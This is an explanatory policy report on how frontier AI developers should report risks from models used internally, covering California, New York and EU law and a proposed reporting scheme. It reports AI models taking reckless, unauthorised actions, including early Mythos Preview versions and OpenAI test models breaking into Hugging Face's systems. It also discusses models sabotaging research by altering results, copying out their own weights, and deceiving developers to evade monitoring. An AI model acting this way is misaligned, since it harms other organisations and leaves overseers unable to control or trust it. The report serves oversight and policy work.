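# Reporting standards for risks from AI models used inside developer organisations

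## What internal use is and why its risks need a record of their own

Internal use is a developer's own use of an AI model that is not available to the public, or not in the same form. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually use a new model themselves first. Engineers write code with it, researchers run experiments with it and safety staff test it, often for weeks or months, before the company decides whether to sell it. The term also covers use of a model already on sale, if staff have a version with more capability, more access or fewer safeguards than customers get.

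That definition comes from Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research organisation. Other writers define internal use differently. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count a system only once it performs tasks inside the company, which excludes tools still under construction. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses a narrower test, counting only models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or running evaluations. That test would exclude a very capable model used only by the sales team. The IAPS definition includes it, which seems right for a record of risk, since an employee who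 wants to misuse a model will not stick to its official purpose.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is a good example because the dates are public. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so Anthropic had no plan for a general release and instead gave access only to a group of launch partners and some 40 other organisations to repair their software.

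### Four kinds of document

Developers already publish a good deal about safety, and it is easy to mix up the documents.

| Document | When the developer writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | In advance, with occasional revisions | What the developer promises to do: the dangers it will test for and the safeguards it will apply |
| System card | When it releases a model | Test results and observed behaviour for that model |
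| Incident report | After something has gone wrong | What happened and how the developer responded |
| Risk report | At intervals, while models are in use | The risks of those models, the safeguards, and the risk that remains |

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess all its models and safeguards together, and a system card for each major release that explains how the new model changes that assessment. Mythos Preview was the first model for which the company published a system card without making the model generally available. Under its earlier practice, a model it withheld from general release would have had no card.

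Frameworks, cards and incident reports leave a gap in the record of internal use that only the risk report fills. A framework contains no facts about the model that staff are using today. The card for Mythos Preview came out 42 days after staff got the model, and an incident report is written only after an incident.

For Delaney and colleagues, the core of a risk report is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It sets out the reasoning so that others can challenge it, but it need not be a formal proof. Safety cases cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) they may therefore give a false sense of safety, especially about rare failures with large effects.

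With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff start work as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. It kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours, while specialists in model behaviour, model internals and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. The model passed, but staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Generally, the model had taken reckless measures to finish a user's task. Anthropic later admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed those versions. It eventually judged the risk manageable but called the surprise a worrying precedent. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an outside review of Anthropic's documents by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), stressed that the most worrying behaviour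 appeared only in monitored use after the 24-hour review. So a safety case that a developer writes before first use has to be revised as staff learn more.

### What sets internal use apart

The most important difference is access, which means that the same model can carry quite different risks in the research department than it does on sale. Inside the company, a model and the people who work with it can often reach the training systems, the security controls, the unpublished code and the model weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy to have the trained model. Kwon and Casper point out that a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, whereas an internal research system may be able to launch training runs and change production code. Some employees can also rewrite the standing instructions that govern a model's behaviour, or connect it to other AI systems that it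 then directs with little human oversight.

Outsiders see very little of how AI companies use their models internally. Once a model is on the market, users complain about it, academics test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. None of this happens while a model is used only internally, so regulators learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where the manufacturer must file trial protocols with the regulator before testing begins. External assurance of AI companies, meaning checks by outside auditors and evaluators, largely leaves out the risks of internal use before release, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

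In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that developers run internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but conceded that there was no public evidence either way. The case for a written record rests on how little outsiders can check, so it would hold even if every developer were behaving well.

Internal models are also usually ahead of public ones, though it is hard to establish by how much. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, Delaney and colleagues could find only that METR, an outside evaluation group, had access for three weeks before release. They note that OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer.

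Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the safeguards, such as training and filters, that make a model refuse harmful requests. They have a legitimate reason to do so, because testers need a model that answers their questions to learn whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in its biological red-teaming, where experts try to draw out dangerous help, and in trials that measured how much the model improved people's work. But the same version is dangerous if a staff member who means harm has access to it.

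Reduced safeguards now separate internal from external use less clearly. Anthropic later released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use with added safeguards and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. In October 2026, Anthropic added three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify. Access to training systems and weights still marks a model as internal, but reduced safeguards alone no longer do.

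### Who could do harm, and what harm

Delaney and colleagues divide the danger by its source, which they call the threat vector. The first is autonomous misbehaviour, in which a model takes harmful action on its own initiative and against its developer's intentions. The second is the insider threat, in which an employee or contractor with authorised access misuses, steals or tampers with a model, perhaps together with a foreign government or a criminal group.

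Either source could lead to any of three harms:

- Sabotage of AI research. A person or a model could undermine safety work, or corrupt the data, code and automated graders that go into training the next model. The damage may build up over several generations and be hard to notice.
- Catastrophic misuse. Someone inside the company could apply an internal model's capabilities to biological weapons, to a large cyberattack or to something else on that scale.
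- Theft of weights. A person or a model could make and distribute an unauthorised copy. The developer's safeguards then no longer apply, and whoever holds the copy can train away any refusals that remain.

Sabotage is the least familiar of these, and it can be subtle. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article of July 2026, described how a model might adjust a few figures, bury an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. In research nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a small distortion is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. According to the article, such behaviour is more likely to be a side effect of a model trying too hard to follow its instructions than part of a grand plan. Harm can also reach other organisations, as it did that month when OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems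 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

Delaney and colleagues exclude plain errors, such as faulty code from a model that wasn't capable enough for the task, because no person or model was pursuing a harmful goal. They also exclude hackers who work without inside help, because an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than a released model's. I find this second exclusion harder to accept, because the risk also depends on who tries to steal the weights. They warn that internal models will become more attractive to thieves as their lead over public models grows, and more valuable targets draw more capable attackers.

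### Why automated research raises the stakes

All of these risks grow as developers hand more of their own research to models. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a summary of the longer work by Stix and colleagues, describes a loop in which a company uses its best model to speed up AI research, develops a better model as a result, and uses that model for the next round of research. Each round may be faster than the last and leave people less time to check the work.

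Parts of the loop already exist. Transformer reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from the companies themselves and measure volume. A model can write most of a company's code while people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

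Delaney and colleagues expect three consequences. Research done at machine speed could move too fast for the people overseeing it to keep up. A model that does research needs wide access to code, training systems and computing power, so its misbehaviour could do more damage. And a company may hesitate to sell a model that speeds up AI research, because its competitors would benefit too. The evidence for this last prediction is mixed. The known figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest that the wait before release has, if anything, become shorter, while Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its cyber capabilities, not to deny rivals a research tool.

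Internal use also matters to people outside the company, even if every product it sells is safe. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of public products. What a company does with its best model today shapes which models the public gets later, and how soon. Delaney and colleagues therefore want risk reports to describe in detail how far research has been automated, to give governments an early sign that capabilities are about to accelerate.

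### How the subject reached the agenda

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, put internal use on the policy agenda with a primer by Stix and colleagues, published on 17 April 2025. Apollo called it the first report of its kind, though a much narrower METR post by Lawrence Chan had discussed the dangers of models before public deployment that January. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release. They also studied how other industries handle dangerous products before sale, and recommended that developers give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal deployment begins.

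Their main worries were loss of control over AI systems and a hidden build-up of power, up to and including a coup by a small group with exclusive use of a very capable model. The IAPS guide covers loss of control as autonomous misbehaviour, but it has no separate heading for the build-up of power. It describes an insider as an employee or contractor who goes rogue, which fits poorly if the people misusing the model run the company.

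A year after the primer, there was still no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. The issue had become more pressing by late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They told her that both had unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to stop training new models, and others discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

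Readers cannot check these claims, and alarmed employees may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The companies' replies to Mills did not settle the matter. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the internal-only idea by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that its responsibility began in training and extended to its own use of its models.

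If developers kept a model internal, they might never publish the system card that accompanies a product launch, and outside researchers would have no public version to test. The developer's own record of how it used the model, and who it had to show that record to, would then matter much more than they do for a model released after six weeks.

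## What the laws of California, New York and the European Union require

California and New York have passed laws that explicitly mention internal use, and the European Union has one that may cover it. Both state laws require a large developer to send the government a summary of whatever risk assessments it has made, but neither prescribes what an assessment must contain. The European rules are much more detailed, but they may not apply to a model that never goes on sale. Drawing on all three laws, Delaney and colleagues state that developers "are required to produce" risk reports on their internal models, which is a stronger claim than the texts support.

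### Who has to report in California

The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties, including those on internal use, apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is a company that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

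The law reaches developers that have not released anything yet, because starting to train a model is enough. The revenue test limits this reach. A laboratory that delayed selling products to concentrate on research could have one of the most capable models in the world and still earn too little to count as "large", since investment is not revenue. Outsiders know least about the models of such a company, and it would not have to tell California how it uses them. The law includes a way to correct this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large" captures well-resourced developers.

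SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish this report for a model it uses only internally.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The duties on internal use concern only "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of these things:

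- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers internal models because it includes the words "storage" and "use", but it fits some of their dangers better than others. A model that copies its own weights out of the company has evaded control. An employee's use of a model for help with a pathogen falls under the first heading.

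A large cyberattack in which an employee steers an internal model is harder to classify, because the second heading covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. It is also odd to say that a model evades control when it does what its user asks. Slow sabotage of safety research fits the definition poorly too, because the definition requires a single incident. A developer could therefore argue that its assessments need not cover either danger, although both are central to the scheme that Delaney and colleagues propose.

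### The duties on internal use

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Others are how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

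SB 53 sets no standard for how good a company's framework must be, as Delaney and colleagues concede in a footnote. Its force comes from requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish, since a company that breaks a published promise can be fined. A cautious legal department may well decide that a vague framework is safest.

The developer's other duty is to report to the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, the developer must send the Office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. The Office has no express power to refuse that schedule.

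### A summary can be much less than a risk report

"Any assessment" covers assessments that find serious risk as well as those that find little. But the sentence does not require a developer to make an assessment, or specify what the summary must contain. SB 53 is more specific about the public transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

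A developer probably cannot avoid the duty by assessing nothing, because its framework has to describe how it assesses internal risk and it must then follow the framework. But the developer writes the framework itself. For example, a company could promise one review of each new model before most of its staff get access. Its safety team could then write two pages concluding that the risk is low, and the company could send California a paragraph with the same conclusion. If that paragraph were materially false or misleading, it would break the law unless the company had written it in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The company probably would not break the law just by sending a short, uninformative paragraph, even one that left out the safeguards, the remaining risk and all of the evidence.

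Delaney and colleagues are right that California requires regular reporting on internal use, but they overstate what the reports must contain. They say the required documents describe safeguards and residual risks, but the provision on summaries mentions neither. Elsewhere in the guide, they acknowledge that developers have wide discretion over the contents and say that their own template goes beyond the legal minimum. A company could use the template to produce a good assessment and then summarise it for the state, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

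### Who sees the summaries

The Office must give developers a confidential way to submit their summaries and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request government documents. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

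This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the system works. From 2027 the Office must produce an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but it has no similar duty for internal-use summaries. The state does not have to publish anything that would show which companies have filed, how often or at what length. The confidentiality rules bind the Office, but developers may still publish their own summaries or describe what they sent, so public knowledge of the filings depends mostly on what companies volunteer.

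### Incidents, deadlines and fines

SB 53 also requires reports after something has gone wrong. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

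The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use.

These thresholds are high. If a spy copied the weights of an unreleased model, the theft would not be a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. An intrusion like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is reportable only if it injures someone or causes damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the models deceived their own developer to escape its controls, other than in a test meant to draw out that behaviour. Regulators would therefore learn much of what they want to know about internal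 use only from the periodic summaries, if at all.

The fine for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the section on fines applies only to large ones.

Employees may be a better check on a thin or dishonest summary. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, and they report this to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share what comes in with their directors every quarter. The definition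 of a critical safety incident is wider for these employees and includes the theft of model weights that leads only to damage to or loss of property.

### What New York does differently

New York's governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an article from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled closely on California's law. The consolidated statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not have to give the state any summaries before then.

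The New York State Assembly's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds for size and computing power as SB 53 and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It also repeats the phrase "any assessment", so the objection to calling the summary a risk report applies in New York too. The bill requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas SB 53 does not include the words "in detail".

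New York gives its regulator more power over the reports. Developers send them to an office within the Department of Financial Services and need its agreement to report on a schedule other than every three months. The office may share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's equivalent provision covers incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention internal-use summaries.

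New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, much less time than California does. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so putting off a conclusion doesn't extend the deadline. Both states give developers 24 hours to report imminent danger. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

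The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the consolidated act, will also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, but need not list its models. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

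The office's power to make rules is probably the most useful difference for internal use. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could apparently use this power to prescribe what a summary must contain, without the legislature having to amend the law.

The RAISE Act is weaker in two respects. Kwon and Casper note that it has no whistleblower provisions like California's. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A public model with customers in the state easily meets this test, but an internal model could fall outside the Act if the developer kept it to staff and computers outside New York.

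### Does the EU's AI Act reach models that never go on sale?

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the risks. Its obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Kwon and Casper. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), it is an open question whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The paper is a chapter of a legal commentary, and Pistillo also co-wrote Apollo's primer.

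The difficulty arises because the Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a system when its provider places it on the market or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Read alone, it therefore seems to exclude models used only internally.

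The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the obligations for models begin once a model is on the market, and do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

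Pistillo examines two ways to reach the opposite result. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines it as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. EU law on deforestation uses a similar phrase to include goods that a trader uses in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also give use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo doubts this reading because it stretches the words' ordinary meaning and leaves hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

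He finds the other argument more persuasive. It runs in four steps:

1. A developer builds its new model into an internal system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's code and computers.
2. Its staff start to use the agent, so the developer has put a system into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
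4. The obligations for general-purpose models therefore apply.

This argument would apply to nearly all internal use, because a model has limited value without tools or permissions. Excluding such models would also be strange, as Pistillo points out, because the Act would then cover internal systems that run on narrow, less capable models but exempt those that run on the most capable ones.

The argument is weakest at its third step, which depends on a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article, a principle that Pistillo himself applies to another recital in the same Act. A developer could reply that Article 2 does not mention putting models into service. It could also cite the same recital's exception for purely internal processes. That exception looks hard to claim for a model that helps build the company's next commercial model,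 since such work is arguably essential to a product. It would fit an internal tool for scheduling meetings much better. On balance, the case for coverage is strongest for automated AI research, where the risk is also greatest, but the question is not yet settled.

The definition of putting into service refers to own use "in the Union", and it is also unclear how courts will interpret this for an American company. The Act would probably cover an internal agent used by staff in a European office. Pistillo suggests that it might apply even if the company keeps the agent in America, provided European staff use the agent's output, such as research results.

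### The exemptions for research

Even if the Act covers internal use in principle, it has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exemption would cover training a model, but it ends when staff start to use the model.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. If improving AI counted as scientific research, the exemption might cover the most important internal uses. Pistillo reads it narrowly, arguing that "solely" excludes models with more than one purpose, which includes almost all general-purpose models, and that Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

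The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes pilot plants and efforts to scale up production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be exempt, but using a model to get more work out of the company's chips would not.

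He admits that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is science, but on a much larger scale than a laboratory, and research done without a product in mind can still end up in the next commercial model.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025, explains how a provider can comply with the Act. It binds only the companies that sign it. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply.

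Signatories give the European AI Office, which regulates these models, a "Model Report", and several of its required contents directly concern internal use. Under Measure 7.1, the signatory describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also describes the versions on the market or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. These should include a helpful-only version if staff are using one. Under Measure 7.3, it describes its current security measures and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

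Two appendices to the Code connect these reports with the dangers of internal use. Appendix 1.3.1 lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must assess. Appendix 4.4 requires protection against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company or commit sabotage. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on their severity.

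On paper, this comes much closer to a risk report than either state law does. But Kwon and Casper point out that signatories have to provide a Model Report when they place a model on the market. They conclude that for a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes its processes at a high level, and any reports of serious incidents.

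This conclusion is in tension with the paper's acceptance elsewhere of the argument from Recital 97. If a developer places a model on the market by building it into an internal agent, the Model Report should also be due at that point. Whether European regulators get a detailed account of an internal model or only a general description of company policy therefore depends on how the dispute over the Act's scope is resolved.

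The dispute matters less for a model that the developer later sells. Signatories must assess systemic risk over the model's whole life, including the period before release, and must describe its past use in the Model Report. The regulator might still receive that report only after the period of internal use had ended.

### Which gaps remain

In January 2026, when New York's amendment was still a bill, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the regulation of internal use. The first, which they called scope ambiguity, is that it is unclear which internal uses the rules cover. Their main example from the state laws is the word "extensively", which neither law defines. The word appears only in the item on reviewing safeguards, so they overstate the problem when they treat extensive internal use as the threshold at which duties begin. The duty to send summaries applies to internal use of any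 extent, so both states have largely resolved the ambiguity on this point. However, neither defines "internal use" itself, and a developer might claim that early testing is not yet use. In Europe, it is still very unclear which internal uses the rules cover.

Static compliance is also a problem, because rules written for products assume that a company finishes a version, assesses it and then leaves it alone for a while. An internal model may change every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, though no single change seemed large enough to report. Quarterly summaries can also be too slow. The 42 days of internal use before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview could have begun and ended between two of them.

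The Code of Practice deals with this better than the state laws. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains access to more tools. But signatories decide what is material, and a long series of small changes may never trigger an update. Kwon and Casper also note that signatories set their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, which could lead them to classify internal use as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards.

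The remaining gap, information asymmetry, is the hardest to close because regulators do not know which internal models exist, and they need some of that information before they can ask for more. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which companies to approach. New York's disclosure statements identify the large developers in that state but not the models they are using. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying data, and neither state's law provides for an independent check of their accuracy. Separate laws and agreements on outside audits could provide one.

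| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk; coverage of models never placed on the market is an open question |
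| Content | Framework covering internal use; summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it | The same, with a framework "in detail" | For signatories, a Model Report on uses, versions, risks, safeguards and security |
| Timing of routine reports | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | When the model is placed on the market, with updates after material changes |
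| Timing of incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient of routine reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Publicity | Framework public, with redactions; summaries confidential | Framework public, with redactions; summaries confidential, but the office may share them within government | Model Report addressed to the AI Office |

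## When to report and in what form: the IAPS proposal

California and New York leave developers to decide what a risk assessment contains. Oscar Delaney, Sambhav Maheshwari, Joe O'Brien, Theo Bearman and Oliver Guest wrote their guide to fill that gap. IAPS published it on 27 April 2026, 20 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is mainly for evaluation and safety teams at frontier developers, but also for regulators and auditors who need to know what a good report looks like. The guide is meant to let a developer write one report that suits California, New York and the European Union.

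A report that followed the guide would still need additions for Europe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with the most capable models, requires two things that the guide doesn't list. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and every update needs a changelog.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) had already outlined a regular report on internal use, though METR does not consider this sample text enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels. In that outline, the developer reports every three months. Delaney and colleagues add a way to decide when the developer must report sooner.

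### Three questions

The developer first asks whether a system is in scope, which it is if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released to the public. Delaney and colleagues list three ways in which this could happen:

- The system is more capable, because it belongs to a new generation or because further training has made it much better at working on its own.
- It has fewer safety and oversight features, as a helpful-only model does.
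- The developer trained it in a new way that makes it harder to rule out harmful aims. Their example is a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of human language.

Fixing a bug in a tool, rewriting the model's standing instructions or adding a single tool does not by itself bring a system into scope. If the system is out of scope, the developer only has to do what the law already requires.

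The test compares a model with the developer's own products, so it is strictest for a company that has released nothing. Every model its staff use would presumably be in scope. But a company that sells a very dangerous model can use equally dangerous ones internally without a new report. It is also unclear whether a model available only to selected partners, such as Claude Mythos 5, counts as released to the public.

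If the system is in scope, the developer checks whether its last safety case still holds. A developer that has never written one needs to do so now. An existing case needs an update if the risk has risen on any of the guide's three factors (means, motive and opportunity), or if there has been a significant unforeseen safety or security incident. The developer then has 14 days to send the update to the regulator. The update must be comprehensive if the case no longer holds as a whole, but can otherwise focus on the parts that have changed.

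If the case still holds and three months have passed since the developer's last report, it sends a quarterly report, which may closely resemble the previous one. The quarterly report is meant to catch risks that build up through many small changes.

The proposal relies heavily on developers to admit when their safety cases have failed, and a company in a hurry could decide every time that its case still holds. The European Code partly addresses this problem. According to the European Commission, signatories must list in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If a developer had written in advance that its case assumes no model can change training code without human approval, it would struggle to treat dropping the approval requirement as a minor change.

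### Six months at an invented developer

Calder, an invented company, sells one model. At the start of the year, its staff use the same version as its customers, so Calder has nothing in scope. The dates below assume that Calder counts the 14 days from the first use of a system or the discovery of an incident, and reports on the last day.

| Date | Event | What triggers the report | What Calder owes |
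|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Safety staff start using a helpful-only version of the public model | It has fewer safeguards, and Calder has no safety case yet | First report, by 26 January |
| 2 March | Researchers start using a more capable successor | It is more capable, and the January case does not cover its abilities | Comprehensive update, by 16 March |
| April to June | Engineers connect the successor to five tools, one at a time | No single tool invalidates the case, but three months pass | Quarterly report, by 16 June |
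| 22 June | An engineer discovers that monitoring of the helpful-only version had failed for nine days | This is a significant security incident that nobody foresaw | New safety case, by 6 July |

The January report can cover capability briefly, because customers already have a model with the same underlying abilities. It should focus on who can use the version that no longer refuses requests. In March, Calder must cover both this version and the successor. Delaney and colleagues let a developer report only on the riskiest of several similar models if it explains why its argument also applies to the others, but an old model without refusals and a new model with them pose different risks.

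The tools are the hardest case. Suppose they let the successor search internal documents, run code, message staff, read experimental results and queue small experiments. Calder could honestly regard each of these as minor. Its staff notice only when they write the June report that the model can now find a problem, write code to test a solution and start the experiment without asking anyone. Delaney and colleagues want an updated safety case when small changes add up to a notably riskier system, so Calder cannot just repeat what it wrote in March. But the model may have had this combination of tools for weeks before the June report.

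The monitoring failure would probably not be a critical safety incident under California's law if it hurt nobody. In that case, the state would learn of it from the new safety case, if Calder chose to follow the guide and send one.

### Rules of form

A developer has an incentive to present its own safeguards favourably. Delaney and colleagues therefore want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, which they say is common practice in nuclear and aviation safety. They also want the developer to admit what it does not know and put bounds on the uncertainty where it can, because they consider false precision worse than acknowledged uncertainty.

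A developer may leave out evidence that the guide lists, but it should explain why, because otherwise a regulator cannot tell a sensible omission from an oversight or a bad result the company chose to leave out. Delaney and colleagues cite the example of METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR explained that some tests for sabotage were unnecessary because the model had only limited ability to work on its own. Full details of the tests, including the prompts, the software around the model and the scoring rules, go in a technical annex so that auditors can check the work and other developers can repeat it.

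The depth of a report should match how much has changed. A large jump in capability calls for expensive work, such as red-teaming or trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. After a quarter with little change, the developer can mostly reaffirm the earlier case and update its figures on access, incidents and usage. It may also reuse a recent study that is still valid. Calder could not reuse its January tests of the old model in March, because the successor can do more.

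The regulator should receive a report that is as complete as reasonably possible. The public should get a summary, from which the developer may cut trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI model might read what the developer publishes and learn how its overseers work.

Evidence about human insiders goes to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because an employee who wanted to steal a model would benefit from knowing how the company vets staff, who gets access and what the monitoring is meant to detect. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems.

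Even if the annex goes only to the regulator outside the company, the developer also has to restrict who can read it internally, because a malicious insider would already be working there. But colleagues are often the people best placed to notice that an access rule is not enforced. METR's example framework has a different arrangement, in which employees can comment anonymously on regular assessments by outside experts. A developer could combine the two approaches by opening the part on autonomous misbehaviour to all staff and showing the annex only to a small group that includes some people from outside the security team.

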